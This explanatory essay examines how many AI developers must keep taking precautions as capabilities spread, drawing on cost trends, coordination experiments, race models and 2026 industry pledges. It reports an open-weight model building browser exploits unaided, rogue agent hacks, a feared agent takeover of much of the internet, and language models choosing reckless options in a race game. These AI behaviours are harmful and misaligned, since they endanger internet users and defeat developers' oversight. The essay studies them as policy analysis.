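Some observers think China has already caught up. In July, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which trailed only the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a ranking by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued that it had overturned the conventional view of a six-to-eight-month lag. But newer tests by Artificial Analysis suggest that Chinese open-weight models are weaker than people had thought, as VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc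 có thể kém hơn* (2026) reports. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months.

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Leading developers sometimes hold back stronger models, so the real gap may be larger.

These lags give a rough count of the developers that would have to comply. If only the very best models are dangerous, it is two or three companies. If models half a year behind the best are dangerous too, it is closer to ten, including Meta, xAI and the strongest Chinese developers. If models a year behind are also dangerous, it could be dozens.

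### How the group grows

Chinese developers trail by less than their shortage of chips would suggest. If the computing power needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the rate Carlsmith cites, a developer with a fourteenth of the leader's computing power would take about 30 months to match what the leader can do now. The measured lag is closer to seven months. Horinger is only one site and Chinese companies rent many chips abroad, which explains part of the difference. They can also learn from what the leaders have already done, and each way of doing this can help other developers catch up too.

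**Cheaper training.** The eight-month figure comes from Epoch AI, and EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* gives its margin of error as 5 to 14 months. Epoch AI also notes that chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates imply that a training run that costs $1 billion today will, after t years, cost

$1 billion ÷ (2^(12t/8) × 1.3^t).

Costs then fall by a factor of about 3.7 a year. The table also shows the slow and fast ends of the margin of error.

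| Years from now | Slow (halving every 14 months) | Central (8 months) | Fast (5 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $180 million | $74 million | $21 million |
| 3 | $77 million | $20 million | $3.1 million |
| 4 | $33 million | $5.5 million | $450,000 |
| 5 | $14 million | $1.5 million | $66,000 |

Today only a large company or a government could risk $1 billion on one model. Many technology firms could spend $20 million, and a small start-up or a rich individual could spend $1.5 million.

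The real decline for outsiders may be slower. The calculation covers a single training run and leaves out salaries and failed experiments. It also assumes that everyone learns the better methods, though companies keep many of them secret. Nobody knows whether a rate measured on past language models will hold for five more years.

**Copying from outputs.** A follower can ask a leading model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. This requires only a customer's access and saves much of the work of discovering how to get good answers. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers. The leader can close suspicious accounts, but it can't stop selling answers without giving up its business.

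Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model without paying to train it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fit on a portable hard drive, and about 35 H100s would have enough memory to run the model. A theft from one company could therefore add a small, unknown group to those whose precautions matter, even if every legitimate developer had complied.

Publishing a model's weights has the same effect as theft, but for everyone at once. The developer can't recall downloaded copies, and users can remove the model's safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out. The hardware needed to run such models also gets cheaper. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from at most a year earlier.

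Hacking shows how quickly this can happen. Software companies often publish a security fix before it reaches their users, and an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. Epoch AI tested whether GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could do that work by itself. In an isolated test environment, the model built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It failed against Chrome. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that the model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, was well below the strongest closed American models at hacking, though CAISI thought it was probably the best open-weight model at the time. But anyone can now use GLM 5.3 to attack Firefox users, whatever Anthropic and OpenAI do with their own models.

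Open release helps defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. It also reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing new models does not yet cover open ones. Such a scheme would leave out the releases that most increase the number of people who would have to comply.

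### Projects that nobody notices

A count of known developers may miss a secret project, perhaps one run by an army or by a company avoiding attention. Such a project might need relatively few chips. China's data centres are hard to count even when nobody is hiding them. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, note that published estimates of the country's total capacity differ by a factor of 15.

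The usual reply is that a site large enough to train a leading model is very hard to hide. Cottier and Bye estimated Horinger's capacity largely from satellite images. They measured the cooling equipment on the roofs, which shows how much heat the chips inside can give off. The buildings in one part of the campus looked nearly identical to the others but had far fewer cooling towers, so they probably held no powerful AI chips. Coloured smears in the images showed that fans were turning, which meant a building was in use. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, giving observers 20 months of warning before the first building was running.

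Satellite monitoring works well for the largest sites, at least for now, but it can't show what the chips are computing or who has rented them. Finding that out would take inspectors working under a treaty or cooperation from cloud companies.

Better methods also shrink the site that a project needs. Suppose training a dangerous model today takes all of Colossus 2, or about 1.1 million H100s. If the computing power needed halves every eight months, a site the size of Horinger would be enough after two and a half years. After five years, the project would need only about 6,300 H100s, which would draw about 13 megawatts at Horinger's rate of power use. Everlyn and colleagues have mapped more than 1,000 data centres in China with a total capacity of about 24,000 megawatts, so the average one has nearly twice the capacity the project would need. If the computing power needed falls as slowly as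 the margin of error allows, the project would still need about 58,000 H100s and 120 megawatts after five years, and a site that large would be much easier to spot.

A patient developer could hide sooner by using fewer chips for longer. With a tenth of the chips, a three-month training run would take two and a half years. The leaders would be far ahead by the time it finished, but their lead would help little if the model were dangerous in itself.

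### How long a small group could be enough

Once the first developer can build a dangerous system, two or three American companies would be the only ones with that ability for roughly four to ten months, if current gaps persist. The best Chinese developers would then catch up. If one of them published its model, as several do now, everybody with enough hardware to run it would also have to comply. So if current gaps and publishing practices continue, compliance by a small group would be enough for less than a year.

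If those ten or so developers all kept their weights private and secure, and limited others' ability to copy their models from outputs, the group might stay small until outsiders could afford to train such a system. If many firms could afford to do so at $20 million, the cost of training a $1 billion system would fall to that level in about three years at the central rate, two at the fast rate and four and a half at the slow rate. A more expensive system would take longer. AI that speeds up AI research could lengthen the period by helping the leaders extend their lead, or shorten it by making cheap training methods easier to find.

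The period has not yet begun for superintelligence, but it is already over for the kind of hacking that GLM 5.3 can do.

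## Whether people sustain a good that the least effort decides

Even if only a few developers can build a dangerous system, each of them has to keep taking care. The weakest-link rule seems to help because, as in Varian's model, no one gains by free riding. Hirshleifer argued that such a group would therefore supply the good efficiently. Since the 1980s, economists have tested this by paying people to play small versions of the game. Pairs often succeeded, but large groups usually failed.

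### Trust and temptation

Much of this research builds on *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to one another. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives the rule for what each student earned per round, in dollars:

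0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

If everyone else is at 7, a student who drops to 6 saves 10 cents of effort but loses 20 cents because the group's minimum falls, and so earns $1.20 instead of $1.30. Because nobody gains by doing less than the rest, everyone choosing 7 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own choice. But every lower common level is an equilibrium too. If everyone is at 3, each earns $0.90, and a student who moves up to 4 alone earns $0.80.

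The game differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting is the better choice whatever the other player does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum scored the usual view of an AI race between two countries, which treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. The table compares those scores with the students' payoffs, reduced to two players and two levels of effort.

| Your choice | If the other player takes care | If the other player doesn't |
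|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link game: effort 7 | $1.30 | $0.10 |
| Weakest-link game: effort 1 | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 4 | 2 |

A player in the weakest-link game does best by matching the other player, whereas a player in the prisoner's dilemma does best by racing, whatever the other does. An agreement in a prisoner's dilemma therefore has to remove the temptation to cheat, perhaps through penalties, while in a weakest-link game it may be enough for the players to convince each other that they will keep their word.

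That can still be difficult. Crawford traces the problem to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's 1755 story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit would have preferred a share of the stag but doubts that the others will wait.

The trust that players need in one another rises quickly with group size. With the students' payoffs, choosing 7 over 1 is worthwhile only if there is a better than 50% chance that everyone else will choose 7, assuming that anyone who doesn't will choose 1. In a pair, the partner has to be more than 50% likely to choose 7. If people decide independently, each of the others has to be 79% likely to choose 7 in a group of four, 93% in a group of ten, and 95% in a group of fifteen.

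### Why large groups failed and pairs succeeded

In Van Huyck and colleagues' experiment, the large groups had 14 to 16 students, who learned only their group's lowest effort after each round. Their first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% of them had dropped to an effort of 1.

The researchers then made effort free for some of these groups, so choosing a high number could no longer lose anyone money. In the first round, 84% of students chose 7, and by the fifth, 96% did. When the researchers brought back the cost of effort, 84% of the students dropped to 1 within five rounds, although they had just seen nearly everybody choose 7. Crawford concludes that the students understood their incentives but were unsure what the others would do.

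Some of the same students also played in pairs, with the original payoffs. When they kept the same partner, 90% reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. When they changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend. So fixed pairs did well partly because they were small and partly because the two players would play together again, which gave each a reason to build the other's trust.

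A second set of experiments by the same researchers suggests that group size alone doesn't make cooperation fail. Groups of nine played a game in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its minimum, and players lost money for straying from the median. Nearly all these groups settled at the median of their first round, high or low, and stayed there. One careless player can't drag down a median the way they can a minimum. If outside defences could similarly absorb a single AI developer's failure, careful developers might find it easier to keep taking care, because one lapse would not make all their effort worthless.

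*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) had reached a more hopeful conclusion a year earlier. Theory predicted the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. The experiments strongly confirmed this when players moved in turn, but when they moved at the same time, the results came only partway to the prediction.

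The two studies are compatible. Harrison and Hirshleifer's weakest-link games had two players, so each had to predict only one other person's choice, and taking turns removed most of the remaining doubt. If two people took turns in the Texas game and the first openly chose 7, the second would earn most by matching it, so the first could choose 7 with some confidence. When 15 students choose in secret, each has to guess what 14 others will do.

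AI developers are in some ways more like the pairs. The leaders are few, know one another, and expect to deal with each other for years. But a developer can't see a rival's level of care as easily as a player sees a number, and the rival can lower it later without telling anyone.

### What raises effort

Someone who goes first in a larger group can set an example. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, tested this with 108 participants at the University of Kent, using the same payoffs as the Texas experiment. In some groups of four, a leader, who either volunteered or was picked at random, chose publicly before the other three. In other groups of three or four, everyone chose at the same time.

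| Group | Average payoff in round 1 | Average payoff in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Four players, no leader | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Four players, leader picked at random | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Four players, volunteer leader | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Three players, no leader | 0.77 | 0.89 |

Leaders helped, but the groups still ended far below the 1.30 they could have earned. Having one fewer player helped at least as much as having a leader. The difference between volunteer and randomly chosen leaders was not statistically significant.

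Followers did respond to a good example, choosing 5.5 on average when the leader chose 7, compared with 3.0 for players in leaderless groups of four. In 37 of the groups with leaders, the minimum fell to 1 in some round. Twelve of these later recovered to a minimum of 5 or more, each time because a leader had chosen 6 or 7, while no leaderless group recovered that far.

Cartwright and colleagues blame the disappointing results mainly on the leaders, who chose 7 in only about a third of rounds. A leader who chooses 1 is certain to earn 0.70, while one who chooses 7 earns at least that much only if every follower chooses 4 or more. Randomly chosen leaders who chose 7 earned 0.64 on average, while their followers earned 0.81. Setting an example helped the group but left the leader with less than the certain 0.70, which is discouraging for a developer that hopes others will copy its caution.

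Communication helps most when every player can take part. Cartwright and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which one player read out a speech urging the others to choose high numbers. The speech worked in groups of two but not in groups of ten. Groups did better when every player could signal their intentions before choosing. Several studies also found that players coordinate more easily when they see everyone's past choices and not just the lowest one, although van Huyck and colleagues' comparison had suggested it would make little difference.

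Players in these experiments all had the same costs, whereas AI developers have different costs and each knows more about its own than about anyone else's. Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, show mathematically that this private information lowers everyone's contribution. A party that suspects another has high costs doesn't want to waste effort by contributing more than the other will.

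In one version of their model, a party values a level G of the good at G − G²/2, and each unit it contributes costs it c. Each party's cost is a random number between 0 and 1, and the chance that it falls below c is √c, so low costs are more common than high ones. A party with no costs would want a level of 1. With n parties, the best equilibrium gives an average level of

1 − n/3.

Two parties therefore reach 0.33 on average, and three reach zero. If everyone first revealed their exact costs, two parties would average 0.5 and three would average 0.4. They would have no reason to lie, because the highest-cost party sets the level and the others are happy to match it. But Barbieri and Malueg find that some would lie if they could report only whether their situation was broadly favourable or unfavourable. A vague pledge to take safety seriously is closer to this kind of report than to a disclosure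 of exact costs.

Large groups can also sustain high effort by starting small. Roberto Weber reported in 2006 that when pairs learned to cooperate and then slowly added newcomers who knew the group's history, some grew to 12 members and kept their effort well above the minimum. Groups that started out large had not managed this. The leading AI developers might likewise agree on high standards while they are few and expect later arrivals to adopt them. But Weber set the pace at which newcomers joined, whereas developers can't decide when a new competitor will catch up.

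Letting players choose whom to interact with worked even better. Riedl, Rohde and Strobel found in 2016 that groups with this choice reached the highest effort, whatever their size. Players who made high efforts excluded those who didn't, and the excluded players soon learned to raise their effort. Total earnings were 40% to 60% higher than in groups without the choice.

The remedy depends on excluded players being unable to lower anyone else's payoff. AI companies could refuse to share research, chips or customers with a lax developer, and the threat might make it more careful. But if the developer kept building and lost control of a superintelligence, excluding it would not have protected anyone.

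### Races between imaginary AI companies

None of these experiments rewarded players for being faster than the others. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) added such a reward and analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. Each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

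Choosing Unsafe also earned more points in every round. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, which the players split if they tied.

A winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk, which the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

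A nine-round race with the 90% maximum shows how strong the temptation to choose Unsafe was. Two players who always chose Safe would tie and receive 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize with a 10% risk of a setback, for an expected 99 points. But if both chose Unsafe in every round, each would expect about 7 points.

Players chose Unsafe in 56% of the first five rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players' willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, also did not predict what they did in the race.

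The rival's behaviour mattered more. When a player was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe as if the rival had also chosen Safe.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with players who were ahead more inclined to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for all these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that the patterns don't show what caused the choices.

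*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared the people's choices with those of seven language models playing the same game, using 60 sets of choices from each model.

| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

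They also ran races with three to five companies, using OpenAI's two nano models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 84% and 87%. Telling GPT-5-nano that its company's boss liked risk was enough to reverse the pattern, and the model then chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63%) than in last place (50%).

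These figures are a poor guide to how safe the models are. In a separate check, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time. Its choices also changed when Pham and colleagues reworded the game without altering the rules. They didn't give all seven models this test, so some of them may have misunderstood the race too.

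In these races, a setback harmed only the player who had taken risks, and a player who always chose Safe could never suffer one. But in a global catastrophe, a careful developer could die from a rival's mistake. The experiments therefore show how competition can push people towards recklessness, but not how they behave when everyone's protection depends on the least careful player.

Sharing the risk could make players either more or less careful. Suppose that either player's setback wiped out both, and that the rival's choices already carried a 90% chance of a setback. Matching the rival's recklessness would raise the total risk only from 90% to 99%, so caution would achieve much less than in the original game. But players might be more careful from the start if they knew that a rival's fear of them could lead to both being wiped out. Rerunning the race with a shared setback would show which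 effect is stronger.

### When speed itself brings profit

A small change to the Texas game shows when it turns into a prisoner's dilemma. Take two developers, and let each gain s dollars for every step by which its effort is below its rival's, at the rival's expense. This stands for the customers it wins by releasing its products sooner. With own effort e, rival's effort r and m the lower of the two, its payoff is

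0.60 + 0.20m − 0.10e + s(r − e).

If both developers are at 7, each earns $1.30. If s is $0.05, a developer that drops to 6 earns $1.25, so it has no reason to drop. If s is $0.15, it earns $1.35 and its rival earns $0.95. The rival then gains by going lower still, and the contest ends with both at 1, earning $0.70 each. When s is above the tipping point of $0.10, a developer earns more by taking less care, whatever its rival does.

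AI developers' incentives likewise depend on how the profit from speed compares with the extra danger to themselves. Suppose a precaution would cost a company $1 billion in lost sales and lower the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. In terms of the company's own interests, the precaution is worthwhile if preventing an otherwise certain catastrophe would be worth more than $1 trillion to it. This calculation leaves out everyone else's losses, which would be far greater.

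Speed brings AI companies customers, investment and staff, so for many everyday precautions they are probably in a prisoner's dilemma. If they came to believe that the next system was likely to kill them, no profit would make up for the danger, and their situation would be much closer to a weakest-link game. Yudkowsky and Soares expect governments that understand superintelligence to see the danger this way, but Aschenbrenner expects them to be tempted to break any treaty before others do.

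Developers can also disagree about which game they are playing. One that thinks the danger is tiny will race whatever the others do. The others may be willing to hold back if everyone does, but they have less reason to once they realise that this one won't. Evidence of danger would then help most if it persuaded the least worried developer.

Laboratory games can't tell us how companies and governments would weigh their own survival. In a typical two-hour session, a Texas student could earn between $5.74 and $35.30, and a bad round cost less than a cup of coffee. The fear of death might make executives far more careful than students, but they also stand to gain far more by winning. Unlike the students, executives can sign contracts, inspect each other's work and ask governments to enforce the rules.

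In other respects the students had an easier task. They knew exactly what each choice would pay, and nobody could fake a high effort. They could also fail, lose a few cents and try again, which a global catastrophe would not allow. The leaders at Kent who rescued their groups, for example, did so after everyone had seen the minimum fall to 1.

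## What one developer's restraint achieves

In the Kent experiment, leaders who set a good example earned less than the people who followed it. An AI developer that slows down similarly risks losing customers, staff and its place at the front of the field. How much its restraint improves everyone's safety depends largely on how its rivals respond. Economists have modelled those responses, and in 2026 AI companies began to provide real examples.

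### An early model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

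Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ / (e × n),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With μ at 1.5 and e at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. With five teams it is 70%. Halving the enmity brings the figure for five teams down to 40%.

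Information increases the risk. If each of the two teams knows its own capability, the risk doubles to 50%, because a team that knows it is weak will take more chances. If they also know each other's capabilities, the risk is 52%, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

In the same set-up, suppose one of the two teams that know nothing about capabilities publicly commits to full safety. If the other keeps its safety level at 0.75, the risk falls from 25% to 16%. But the other team does better by raising its safety level to 0.90, because it no longer needs to cut safety as much to win, and the risk then falls to 5.5%. The committed team also gains, because its chance of building a working AI rises from 37.5% to 44%. That chance would have dropped to 35% if its rival had not reacted.

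So a lone promise can do a lot of good if the rival sees and believes it. But the teams in the model choose only once, while a real developer can slow down, watch what its rivals do and speed up again.

### When the fastest developer sets the danger

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any moment. Safety, which stands for the state of alignment research and society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed below the companies' top speed. The danger depends on

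D = max(A₁, A₂) − X,

where A₁ and A₂ are the companies' capabilities and X is the level that safety has reached. If D is zero or less, there is no danger. If D is above zero, a disaster can happen at any time, and it would end both companies' profits for good.

Restraint is a weakest-link good in this model because the company that holds back least determines the danger for both. Suppose the leader is level with safety and four months ahead of its rival, and that safety advances at half the top speed. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, the rival needs eight months of racing to catch up, and nobody is in danger until then. After that, the danger depends on whether the rival slows down too. A company in second place can't directly reduce the danger by holding back.

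Whether companies will hold back depends on the hazard rate. Suppose a year of progress at top speed adds 20% to a company's own profits and takes 10% off its rival's, safety again advances at half the top speed, and the hazard rate is the same whenever capability is ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give three regions:

- Below 5% a year, only racing is stable. Racing side by side makes each company's profits grow 5 percentage points a year faster than pacing would, which outweighs the danger to its business.
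- Between 5% and 10%, racing and pacing are both stable. Both companies would earn more by pacing, but each prefers to race if it expects the other to.
- Above 10%, pacing is stable and all-out racing isn't. Slowing to the speed of safety costs a leader 10 points of profit growth a year, which is now less than the danger it escapes, so it will slow for a while even if its rival never does.

In the middle region, slowing down alone isn't enough to bring about pacing. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader slows down, its rival keeps racing, and the leader ends up worth about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. The same slowdown leaves the leader better off if the rival also slows down after catching up. A threat to resume racing can then keep both companies at the slower speed.

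Faster safety research makes pacing easier. In the example, if safety advanced at 90% of the top speed, the boundaries between the regions would fall from 5% and 10% to 1% and 2%. But pacing can fail if capability is already far ahead of safety. The leader then prefers to race, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean years of lost growth while the existing models remained dangerous.

These companies care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if they also considered the harm a disaster would do to everyone else.

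Hidden progress makes pacing harder. If rivals see a model only when its developer releases it, a company that breaks its word can build up a lead before anyone responds. In the middle region, pacing therefore holds only if the lag between development and release is short enough. In the example, where the hazard rate is 6% a year and companies discount future profits by 15% a year, the lag can be at most about two years. AI moves much faster than the example, and if every rate were ten times higher, the limit would be about 11 weeks.

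Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour letting outside evaluators track models before release. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing about rivals increases the danger, but the teams in their model could not respond to a broken promise. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a hidden model is harmless until release. The Hugging Face attack contradicts that assumption, which is another reason outside evaluators would be useful.

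### When every developer adds a share of the danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering behind AI and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out the future value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize, and a developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win it.

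Each developer has a cumulative hazard, which is its hazard rate added up over the whole period. Gan averages them:

H = (H₁ + H₂ + H₃) / 3,

and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). This is a summation rule in which each developer supplies a third of the danger.

Gan then asks how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard to be worth accepting. For the three developers as a group, the only cost of waiting is that profits arrive later, which Gan puts at 0.25% a month. A month's delay is therefore worthwhile to them if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, a hurdle of 0.25%.

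A developer deciding for itself has a much higher hurdle. It counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates, so the same cost of waiting weighs three times as heavily, which makes 0.75%. It also fears losing the prize. Each month of head start improves its odds against a rival by about 7.5%, it has two rivals, and the prize makes up half of what is at stake, which adds another 7.5%:

3 × 0.25% + 2 × 7.5% × ½ = 8.25%.

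Gan rounds this to 8.3%, 33 times the group's hurdle. The developers therefore reject many delays that would leave them all better off if everyone accepted.

| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
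| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule almost stops capability research for years. Gan assumes that the developers' computing power doubles every six months, so AI still keeps improving. A rule that could add only a year would achieve about 40% as much as the common rule.

These inputs are assumptions, and Gan calls the results a scenario. The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that figure. If full-speed development carried a 25% risk instead, a racing developer's hurdle would be 1.7%, and the common rule would lower the risk to 3.8%.

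The case for slowing down depends even more on another assumption, that safety researchers keep learning as time passes. Without that learning, delay would only prolong the danger, and Gan finds that even the common rule would not slow anyone.

Gan's model also gives figures for restraint by one developer while the other two do what suits them best:

| Research share of the restrained developer | Rivals' research share in response | Risk if only one holds back | Risk if all three do | Share of the full reduction |
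|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

A reduction from 75% to 57% is large, although much smaller than the common rule would achieve. Most of it doesn't depend on the rivals, since the risk would still have fallen to 61% if they had carried on at 50%.

The rivals' reaction is less certain than it appears from the table. They slow down here partly because the prize is large. If the prize were smaller, a modest slowdown by one developer would make the others speed up.

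The next table compares Gan's rule with Fudenberg and Koh's idea that the fastest developer determines the danger. It uses Gan's hazards and assumes that when some developers stop, the rest continue as before.

| Developers that almost stop capability research | Risk if dangers average out | Risk if the fastest developer sets the danger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| One | 61% | 75% |
| Two | 39% | 75% |
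| All three | 6% | 6% |

The middle column matches the view that risks add up, since every developer that stops makes people safer. The right-hand column matches the weakest-link view, since the first two developers to stop achieve nothing until the third joins them. A lone developer could still help there by persuading its rivals to slow down. If they cut their research share to 35%, as in Gan's model, the risk would fall to about 71%.

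The better rule depends on where the danger comes from. If each company might have its own accident through poor security or careless training, each one adds to the total danger. If only models above a certain capability are dangerous, and nobody knows how to control them, the danger depends mostly on the first company to build one.

### If developers published everything

Gan finds one way to slow the race without a common rule. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so speed would no longer help anyone win the prize. Each developer's research would also advance its rivals' models, so the developer would bear the full danger its research added. In Gan's model, developers then slow to the pace a common rule would set because doing so is in their own interest.

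This works only if publication is complete and immediate. A developer that publishes late has a head start until then, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to race again. Gan also leaves out foreign competitors, who would receive the findings too. Publication could therefore remove three companies' reason to race while enabling more developers elsewhere to build a dangerous system.

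### What AI companies did in 2026

In February, Anthropic weakened a promise of restraint, saying it would no longer hold back potentially dangerous AI if rivals were close to matching it (Dawn, 2026). This is roughly what one would expect of a voluntary pledge about speed under Gan's model.

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI might soon be able to design its own successors. It argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, but that a pause by one company "accomplishes much less" than a joint one because it would mainly change who led. A slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe.

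In Anthropic's view, a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to check on the others. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI took a different position that week, arguing that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules.

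In July, a letter from staff at the leading AI companies, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It gathered more than 1,300 signatures. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, stressed that the letter asked for preparation and not for an immediate slowdown. The signatories asked for the means of a joint pause, but did not call on their own employers to pause first.

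The break-ins that summer led to some pauses. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, making it the second of the leading developers to disclose such a step.

Amodei then called for pacing in September, giving two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And the Hugging Face attack suggested that a swarm of agents as badly aligned as those in July, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

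The plan had three steps. Each leading developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this is useful for one company to do because it shortens the time that company could race unseen. But rivals that don't open themselves to outside evaluators can still break their commitments.

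Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support for pacing. A company can support an idea in public while giving up very little, so this support is weak evidence of what the companies will do.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia followed with a joint commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that its internal controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies also plan to meet regularly to set safety standards.

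Kanchwala (2026) points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord isn't legally binding. Gan adds that it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, so each signatory gains as much as before from speeding up.

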